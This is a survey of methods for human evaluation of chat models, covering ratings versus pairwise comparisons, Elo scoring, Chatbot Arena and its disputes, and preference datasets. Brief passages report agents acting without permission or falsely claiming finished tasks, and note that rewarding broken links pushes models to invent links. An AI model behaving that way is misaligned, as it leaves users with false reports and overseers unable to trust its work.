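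No method worked best for every pair of models. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked best when one model had no fine-tuning, since that model often gave replies that didn't fit the conversation. The researchers suggest that such replies are obvious to someone who is talking to the model and sees a better reply next to them. The length difference showed up mainly in comparisons, presumably because it is easy to see which of two texts is longer when they are side by side. The two rating methods were slightly better than the comparisons at distinguishing the large model from the small one.

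The table is less clear than it looks, partly because it relies on the assumption that the standard version is better. That assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning but less safe for size, since BlenderBot's largest model had already lost to a smaller one, so a result of 49% may be correct.

The other is how the researchers counted. For the two per-turn methods, they dropped the first turn or two and reduced each conversation to a single result. When raters rated every reply, a conversation counted as a success if at least half of the replies passed. When raters chose at every turn, the conversation went to the model that won more turns. Counting by majority exaggerates any steady advantage. For example, a model that wins 60% of single turns will win about 68% of best-of-five contests. When the researchers counted every turn equally, the 93% fell to 80% and the 74% fell to 63%. Still, their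 estimates of how many hours of work each method needed for a significant result followed much the same pattern.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, got a result less favorable to comparisons. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 turns with four chat models, and professional annotators judged them for overall quality and seven other qualities, such as consistency and relevance. The four models make six pairs, so across the eight qualities each method had 48 chances to find a significant difference. The table shows how many each method found at the 5% level and the median time it took.

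| Method | Overall quality (of 6) | All eight qualities (of 48) | Minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert rating of every turn | 4 | 26 | 19.9 |
| Likert rating of the conversation | 1 | 18 | 2.8 |
| Choice between two conversations | 1 | 6 | 4.4 |

Six of the 48 tests were significant, when chance alone would have produced two or three if the models had been identical. The comparisons found so few differences partly because they record only which conversation won, while Likert ratings also record by how much. There were only 32 comparisons for each pair of models, so a model had to win 23, or 72%, to reach significance. The task was also hard, because although it is fairly easy to say which of two long conversations was better, judging which was more consistent means keeping track of about 60 turns. On overall quality, the comparisons did as well as the conversation ratings,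 and annotators agreed more closely on the comparisons.

The researchers' own method, ABC-Eval, replaces general scores with yes-or-no questions. Annotators check every reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as whether the model contradicted itself, ignored the user or got a fact wrong. They train on three practice conversations for each task and have to pass the last one. The question about wrong facts distinguished the models in all six pairs, and the one about self-contradiction did so in five. The answers are also more useful to a developer than an average of 3.8, because they show what needs fixing. For example, 15 to 20% of the replies went against common sense.

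ABC-Eval takes about 15 minutes per conversation, even after the researchers cut the list of questions. They concede that a plain Likert rating of the whole conversation may be the best use of annotators' time for measuring overall quality. They tested only four models and one group of annotators, so their ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, but their results contradict the idea that comparisons are always more sensitive than ratings.

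### Is comparing really easier?

Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, make the usual case for comparison, which is that a rater must keep a consistent standard to give scores but not to choose between two things. They studied 3,608 conversations that Amazon customers had held with a chat program and then rated from 1 to 5. The customers gave 44% of them the top score. An expert re-rated 50 of these conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Experts then compared pairs of conversations, and about a third of their choices went against the customers' ratings. The share was 45% for pairs whose ratings differed by one point.

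This shows that the customers' ratings were unreliable, but it doesn't show that comparing replies is easier than rating them, because customers did the rating and experts did the comparing. The two experts agreed very well, with a kappa of 0.83, but they were trained researchers, and the study discarded every pair with the verdict "cannot tell".

A fairer test has the same people use both methods. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in one translation at a time, to mark errors in two side by side, and to choose the better of two. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, the translators marked it consistently about 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and about 67% if they saw them together. So even professionals looking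 for definite mistakes shift their standards from one translation to the next.

The gains in agreement between translators were smaller. For Chinese to English, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 for marking errors in one translation, 0.25 for marking two together and 0.24 for choosing the better of two. For English to German, the figures were 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. Choosing cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, but it barely raised agreement. Agreement rose most when translators saw both texts and had to mark the errors. In both side-by-side methods, agreement was highest on the shortest passages, so comparing seems to get harder as the texts get longer.

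Standards also drift over time. Smith and colleagues found that their absolute ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, probably because different workers were available, and they had to collect ratings for all four models at once to keep the results comparable. A 4.1 from one month therefore can't safely be compared with a 4.0 from another. Pairwise comparisons suffer less from this, because the same workers judge both models on the same day.

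A compromise between the two methods is to have raters score each reply against a fixed example. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) tested this approach on coherence. Some raters scored replies from 1 to 6, some ranked three replies from best to worst, and some gave each reply a number relative to a human reply worth 100. On a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, the plain scale reached 0.83, the ranking 0.80 and the scale with the human reply 0.92. On a stricter measure, which also falls when some raters are harsher than others, the ranking did slightly better than the plain scale, but the scale with the human reply again beat both. This scale works partly as a comparison, since everyone measures against the same reply, but its scores still show how good each reply is.

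Order affects both methods. A rater who has just seen a very bad reply may be generous to the next one, and the first model a rater evaluates can set the standard for the rest. Within a conversation, later replies seem to influence the final score more. In the ratings that Smith and colleagues collected, that score followed judgements of the last few turns more closely than judgements of the first. In a comparison, raters may favour one side of the screen, which is easier to fix because researchers can randomise the side on which each reply appears.

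Ties are a bigger problem for comparisons. Two replies can be equally good, and a rater who has to choose will then pick one for some trivial reason. Many studies therefore offer degrees of preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants could call one response much better or slightly better, or say that the two were about the same. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers dropped the slight preferences from their tests. Ten people is a small group, but the result suggests that many narrow choices record little more than the mood of the day. (Language models acting as judges have a related fault. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025),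 they tend to name a winner even when two responses are equally good.)

Comparisons don't always produce more agreement either. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, pairs of raters agreed on 74.6% of yes-or-no labels but on only 57.6% of choices between two responses, not much above the 50% expected by chance. *AttuneBench* attributes this to real differences in what people like. That seems plausible, and if it is right, a better method would not remove the disagreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), however, experts judged paintings both ways and agreed more closely when comparing them than when rating them.

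The strongest recent evidence for comparison comes from a study of lawyers' judgments. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write work for 30 legal tasks, prompting it to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either compared two pieces of work or scored one against a rubric, a list of specific points to reward or penalize. The comparisons matched the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. With only three pieces to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the comparisons must have got the order exactly right for most tasks. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring.

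Single judgements were much less accurate. One comparison picked the intended winner 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. The high correlation comes from combining about 50 comparisons per task. The study also defines quality as the level that the prompts asked for, with no independent measure, although a lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic. If the weaker work was worse in ways that the rubric didn't list, its score would hardly fall, however carefully the lawyers applied the rubric. The result also doesn't show that comparisons would beat Likert ratings by the same margin, because a rubric is quite different from an overall mark out of five.

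Even when comparisons work well, a 60% win rate doesn't show whether both models are excellent or both are useless. Absolute ratings record that difference, at least when raters notice the flaws in the replies.

Developers can get both kinds of information by asking for both. For *Command A* (2025), a report on the AI company Cohere's model of that name, annotators first scored each of two responses from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) and could label common faults. They then chose between the two on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle, and the order of the responses was random. The win rate counts each tie as half a win:

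win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + ties + losses)

A model with 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 55%. Another with 55 wins, no ties and 45 losses has the same win rate, although annotators preferred one response over the other more often. The developers counted "slightly better" and "much better" alike in this score, and found that weighting them differently didn't change the ranking of models. They kept the five-step scale because it helped annotators feel confident in their choices.

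## Turning choices into a ranking

A win rate depends on the opponent. A model that wins 55% of its comparisons with a weak rival may be worse than one that wins 45% against a strong rival. This hardly matters when developers compare a new version with the old one. But a public ranking may include over 400 models, which form more than 80,000 pairs, and raters will never compare most of those pairs. Rankings of chat models therefore usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength score and predicts win rates from those scores. The best-known such ranking comes from Arena, a website where anyone can vote on answers from anonymous models.

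### From win rates to Elo scores

The formula is easiest to derive from odds. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bradley–Terry assumes that odds multiply, so if A has odds of 1.5 against B, and B has odds of 2 against C, then A has odds of 3 against C.

Now pick any model as a reference, R, and let s_A be the odds that A beats R. The odds that R beats B are then 1/s_B. Multiplying along the chain from A through R to B gives:

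odds that A beats B = s_A × (1 / s_B) = s_A / s_B

Odds of s_A to s_B correspond to this probability:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The numbers s_A and s_B are the strengths. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the website, use the natural logarithm of the strength instead, which turns the multiplication into addition. The Elo scale, from chess, does the same with different units:

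Elo score = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant

The constant is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores mean anything. If A leads B by D points and wins with probability P, then:

D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A model that beats another 85% of the time has odds of 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.67. The base-10 logarithm of 5.67 is 0.753, which multiplied by 400 gives a lead of about 301 Elo points. Conversely, a 15-point lead means odds of 10^(15/400), or 1.09, and a win rate of about 52%. When two models are nearly even, each percentage point of win rate is worth roughly 7 Elo points.

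### Fitting scores to votes

The usual way to find the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A won 60 of 100 comparisons with B. If A's true chance of winning is P, the probability of that particular run of results is:

P^60 × (1 − P)^40

This is largest when P is 0.6 and about seven and a half times smaller when P is 0.5. To rank all the models, a program multiplies together the terms for every pair and adjusts the strengths until the product is as large as possible. Each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. The method needs a chain of comparisons connecting every model to every other. If no one had compared a model in one group with a model in another, all the scores in either group could rise by 200 points without making the votes less probable.

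Chess federations traditionally update a player's Elo score after each game, so the score depends partly on the order of the games. Arena began with this method, then switched to fitting all the votes together, which Chiang and colleagues consider better for estimating the models' strengths. People still often call the results Elo scores because the scale is the same.

Every score is uncertain. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate (the typical size of a chance error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 50.4% to 69.6%. A's estimated lead in score is 70 points, with an interval from 3 to 144. With 600 wins in 1,000, the interval narrows to between 49 and 93 points.

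Arena's intervals remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation. In that case, they describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, not the error from using the wrong formula. Arena, then called LMArena, also turned these intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. A model in sixth place may therefore range from second to eleventh.

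Ties need a further decision, and it can change the scores a good deal. Suppose A has 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses against B. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 60% and its lead is 70 points. If the program drops the ties, A has won 40 of 60, and its lead is 120 points. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a third method in 1967, which gives ties a probability of their own. It adds a number θ, which is larger when ties are more common:

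P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + θ × s_B)

The same votes give a θ of about 2.4 and a lead of 85 points for A. A third or more of Arena's votes have been ties, so anyone comparing scores from two rankings should check how each treats ties.

### Does one strength per model work?

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds that A beats C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, which is a win rate of 69%. If raters instead split evenly between A and C, the difference could be due to chance in 20 comparisons, but in 100 the result would be about four standard errors below the prediction. The most likely explanation would then be that C is good at something A does badly, or that the raters who compared A with C asked the models for different things than the other raters did.

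No set of strengths can reproduce these three results. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, maximum likelihood puts A 23 points above B and C 23 points below B. The fitted win rates are 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C, none of which matches the observed rate. The ranking would still list A first and would not show that people liked C just as much as A.

Real votes fit the formula better than that. In Chiang and colleagues' results, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its comparisons with an older GPT-4, which won 59% of its comparisons with Claude 2.1. From these rates, the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Claude 2.1 in 75% of comparisons, and it won 76% of 3,053.

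Three results in the same table form a cycle. Mixtral beat GPT-3.5 51% of the time, GPT-3.5 beat Claude 2.1 51% of the time, and Claude 2.1 beat Mixtral 52% of the time. But with 869, 351 and 744 comparisons, all three results are within about one standard error of 50%, so the models may have been equal. A larger mismatch involves Mixtral and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Mixtral should have won 68% of its comparisons with the smaller one but won only 53%. That result comes from 66 comparisons, and a table with 220 possible groups of three models will contain a few results like it by chance.

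The assumption looks worse when the votes are divided by subject. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a language model judge GPT-4 against Llama 2. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations, which are leads of about 585 and 23 Elo points. These figures are rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, but an overall lead would clearly depend on how many voters asked about each topic.

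### How Arena collects votes

Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened the website in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any message, and the site shows the answers of two models side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode in which visitors choose the models. The researchers also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, since a visitor could otherwise identify a model by asking it.

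The scores reflect only differences between models, so a "both are bad" vote can't lower both models' scores, and the scores can't show whether voters as a whole are becoming harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used Arena votes to study whether voters are becoming pickier, partly because many models on the site are fixed versions that people judge for months.

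The site, not the visitor, chooses each pair. If one model nearly always beats another, a further vote between them adds little. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. For a pair with n votes so far, whose results vary with standard deviation σ, the reduction is:

σ/√n − σ/√(n + 1)

The researchers tested the rule by simulating votes between models of realistic strengths. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates to a given precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairs. For estimating scores, the reduction was small, from 17,200 votes with random pairs to 16,400 with the rule.

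Uneven sampling can distort the ranking because a single strength score doesn't exactly predict how a model will do against every opponent. A model that often faces opponents it does unusually well against would get too high a score. Arena corrects for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the chance of drawing that pair, so a vote on a pair drawn four times as often counts a quarter as much. The calculation is in *Arena-Rank*, the open-source program LMArena uses to produce the ranking.

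### Who votes, and how well

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single answer and could not penalize a model for contradicting itself ten turns later. The prompts were varied. Software sorted them into 600 topics, including poetry, coding and medical questions, and the largest topic held only 1% of them.

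Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Arena now also mentions students, developers and everyday users, but voters still choose to take part, so the votes don't include those of, for example, a nurse who uses a chat model at work but has never heard of Arena.

To check the votes, the researchers had graduate students at Berkeley judge a random sample of the same comparisons. The students didn't know which model had written which answer and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, looking up facts. They agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases. Two students agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

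Chiang and colleagues call this agreement high, but GPT-4 Turbo was one of the two models in every comparison and won 76% to 89% of them, depending on who judged. If a voter and a student had each favoured it that often without reading the answers, they would still have agreed about 67% to 75% of the time, or somewhat less allowing for ties. The lowest of the four agreement rates, 72.8%, falls within that range.

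Even a lot of careless voting can leave the ranking intact, because random mistakes mostly make models look closer together without changing their order. GPT-4 Turbo beat a small Llama 2 model 81% of the time with voters, a lead of 254 points. With the students it won 87% and 89% of the time, leads of 329 and 370 points. The researchers attributed the voters' disagreement with the students mostly to mistakes and missed factual errors. Mistakes that consistently favour one style of answer are more serious, because more votes don't cancel them out. Surge AI, which sells human judgements of AI and so has an interest in the matter, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52%, which it blames on voters' taste for answers that merely look impressive.

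Arena also looks for people who vote at random or try to manipulate the results. The original method compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs and flags anyone whose choices are too improbable. In a test with 25 ordinary users and 25 odd ones, such as one who sent "hi" a hundred times, the stricter setting caught 13 of the odd users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The 12 it missed tended to behave strangely only some of the time.

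### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The announcement, quoted on the blog thezvi, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. The public version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

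Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena promised to change its rules.

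Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. The score may well have been accurate, since voters did prefer that version's answers, but people who downloaded Maverick because of the score got a different model.

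### Publishing the best of several scores

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. They found no private tests by academic labs in those months. Arena published a score only for the version that a company released, so a company could test many versions, release the one that scored highest and never disclose the rest. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

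Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model whose true score is μ. Their measured scores, X and Y, each differ from μ by a chance error with standard deviation σ. The higher of the two can be written as:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first part averages μ. The second is never negative, and for errors that follow a bell curve it averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. With more copies, the excess grows:

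average published score = μ + σ × m_N

Here m_N is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for 2 copies, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Near an even win rate, a score based on n votes has a σ of about 347/√n points, which is 11 for 1,000 votes and 6.3 for 3,000. These figures treat every vote as a win or a loss.

| Identical copies tested | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
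|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, of about 20 points each way, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

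LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in the summary and about 50 from 20 in the text. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary, and that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what chance alone produces with 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the versions.

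Private testing also helps a company find a better model when the versions really differ. Suppose the true strengths of 10 versions have a standard deviation of 11 points, and the chance errors in their scores have the same standard deviation. The winner's score will be about 24 points above the average version's true strength. About 12 of those points are a real advantage, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. The other 12 are luck, which shrinks as new votes come in. If the ranking combines 1,000 votes from the test with 9,000 later ones, only about one point of luck remains.

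Willison thought Arena's first reply missed the most interesting part of the criticism. If companies can submit dozens of models and hide all but the best score, they have a strong incentive to game the rankings, and the public loses useful information about how often the companies' attempts fail. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

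The study also criticized LMArena for giving some companies far more data than others. Across about two million comparisons, Google's and OpenAI's models received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, whereas no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. It also said that the study had undercounted open models, whose share was 40.9%. That is close to the study's own figures for models with downloadable weights and fully open-source models, which add up to about 39%.

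More data matters because companies can train on it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts like Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, with no human votes involved. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps a model with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many points a company would gain on Arena itself.

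The study also found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on votes cast when the prompts and opponents were different, and it may have few opponents in common with newer models. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena's policy since April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets companies test several anonymous versions of a model before a release, receive the results privately, and withdraw versions during testing. If a company releases a model it has tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but companies still don't have to disclose the versions that did badly. The policy also addresses part of the Maverick problem.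 If a company wants a score for a model it has opened to Arena's visitors before general release, it must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one released generally.

On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and over 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points. The table shows Gemini's lead over some other models as win rates, counting ties as half wins. The conversion is approximate because Arena also adjusts scores for the style of the answers.

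| Opponent | Score | Gemini 4 Carbon's lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

Distinguishing a true 7-point lead from a draw would take roughly 9,500 direct comparisons. In the software and IT category, Arena (2026) placed Gemini 4 Carbon one point ahead of the next model, a lead that would take over 400,000 comparisons to distinguish from a draw. The top models are also close enough for the selection effect to matter. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 identical copies with 1,000 votes each adds 17 points on average, which would have lifted the tenth model to third. Further down the table, the public version of Llama 4 Maverick was 260th. A small model near the bottom, such as Granite 4.1 8B, could still expect to win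 about one in five comparisons against the leader, evidently because many everyday requests are easy enough for either model.

Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, giving them detailed analyses of how their models do with Arena's users. It launched the service in September 2025, and by June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. In the announcement, Arena said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party.

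Arena has a conflict of interest because it depends on money from companies whose models it ranks. Blind voting limits how much it could favor a customer, and there is no evidence here that paying raises a model's score. But Arena decides which models appear, how often they appear, and how to adjust the results, so its published code and rules matter more than they did when it was a university project.

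Those adjustments have become more complicated. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since May these votes have counted towards the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured answers from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate its size and remove it from the scores.

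Votes on answers are also a poor way to judge agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A user who sees only the finished report can't easily tell whether the agent did everything it described. In June, Arena launched a ranking of agents based on signs from real sessions, such as whether users downloaded the files, expressed disapproval or had to ask again. In October it added the Alignment Index, which measures how often agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's first version, IT之家 reports, although none was in the top 15 of November's text ranking.

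These measures have also needed revision. Arena's steerability score, which measures how well an agent follows a user's directions, originally counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This gave agents that made more mistakes more chances to earn credit, and gave no credit to an agent that made none. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. Two weeks later, it replaced a similar score for recovering from command-line errors with one that counts the errors, and it now uses a language model to decide what qualifies as an error.

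## Preference datasets and the people behind them

Arena uses its votes mainly to rank models. Developers also train models on people's choices, which requires a preference dataset, a collection of prompts with two or more responses to each and a record of which one a rater preferred. A few people can supply most of a dataset, so it matters who they are, which responses they see and what instructions they get.

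### What one record contains

A made-up record about the hottest planet might contain:

- the prompt, "Which planet in the solar system is the hottest?"
- response A, the explained answer, in which carbon dioxide traps the heat
- response B, the flawed answer, in which Venus is the planet closest to the Sun
- the choice, "B is slightly better"
- a number that identifies the rater

The record doesn't show why the rater chose B. They may have believed the false reason, or noticed the mistake and liked the wording anyway.

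The meaning of a choice depends partly on who wrote the prompt. Anthropic's workers wrote their own, so they knew what they wanted when they compared the responses. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on people's rankings, most prompts came from customers, and about 40 contractors judged the responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe asking the contractors to infer what each customer wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The researchers acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have guessed wrong.

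Raters can only choose among the responses they see, and two responses from the same model are often similar. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between language models and people born in 75 countries. Participants scored responses from up to four models at the start of a conversation, then two responses at a time from the model they had scored highest. The scores were closer together when both responses came from the same model.

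Instructions to raters vary a good deal. PRISM had no guidelines on what makes a response good. For Nvidia's dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told raters of computer code to consider whether it had enough comments, and raters working in languages other than English to penalize responses in the wrong language. OpenAI's contractors had to put helpfulness first when they judged responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore reasonably prefer one of two responses in training and the other in the evaluation.

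The last decision is how much of each judgement to keep. PRISM participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. These scores show how strongly someone preferred a response, which a simple choice between responses does not. Dropping ties also loses information. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used 128,317 English votes that Arena had released, of which 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad".

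### Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data

Anthropic released one of the first large public datasets of this kind, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers asked a model for help with any task that involved only text. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The base set contains 44,000 of these helpfulness comparisons. A conversation typically produced about four, so they come from roughly 11,000 conversations.

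The base set also contains 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response at each turn. Anyone who trains a model on these comparisons therefore has to treat the worker's pick as the response to avoid. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so these conversations tended to get worse, while the helpfulness conversations improved. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise letting workers pick the better response in both tasks.

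Two later sets used stronger models. One added 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons of responses chosen using a reward model, typically from 16 candidates. The other added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from models that Anthropic had already trained on people's choices and updated about once a week. Including the earlier comparisons, the total is about 162,000.

The researchers recruited mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Early on, about 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement with others, which could have removed some of the best ones. When they had tried having workers review one another, those who brought up difficult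 topics often got lower agreement scores because the responses were harder to compare.

Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred one response. The instructions told them to choose a button near the middle if the responses were equally good or both had serious problems. The researchers then dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference and counted all the others equally. This probably removed many pairs in which both responses were bad. Removing such pairs is useful for training, but it also removes evidence of how often both responses were bad.

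Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Workers could have discovered this by trying the links, and their detailed instructions were to check specific claims, view any link "with great suspicion" and never reward the model for a falsehood. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encourages speed and may partly explain these choices. A model trained on them gets a higher reward for inventing links.

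### How the main datasets differ

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released OpenAssistant, a dataset built by volunteers, as an alternative to the private data of large laboratories. Volunteers wrote messages, including most of the assistant's replies, and ranked one another's replies. The reward models were therefore trained on rankings of mostly human writing but had to score a language model's writing. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why reinforcement learning helped their models less consistently than it had helped OpenAI's.

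Arena has released only a small part of its votes. The first release covers April to June 2023 and includes 96 languages, according to *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024). *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) counts 32,980 comparisons of 20 models in that release after removing duplicates. Singh and colleagues count 106,000 votes in a release from summer 2024. Another release followed in 2025.

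Meta's Community Alignment is the newest of the six datasets in the table. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) describes the dataset, for which people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses. The raters also explained their reasons for 44% of the choices.

| Dataset | Size | Raters | Languages | Type of judgement |
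|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Paid workers, of whom 143 answered a survey | English | The more helpful, or more harmful, of two |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 161,443 messages with 461,292 ratings | Over 13,500 volunteers | 35 | Rankings, plus scores for qualities such as humour |
| Arena's releases, 2023–2025 | About 33,000, 106,000 and 140,000 votes | Visitors to the site | 96 in the first release | A, B, tie or "both bad" |
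| PRISM, 2024 | 68,371 scored responses in 8,011 conversations | 1,500 paid participants | English | Score from 1 to 100 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 paid annotators from 77 countries and regions | English and 13 others | Six degrees of preference, or "neither is valid" |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 233,319 choices | 3,603 paid annotators | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | Best of four |

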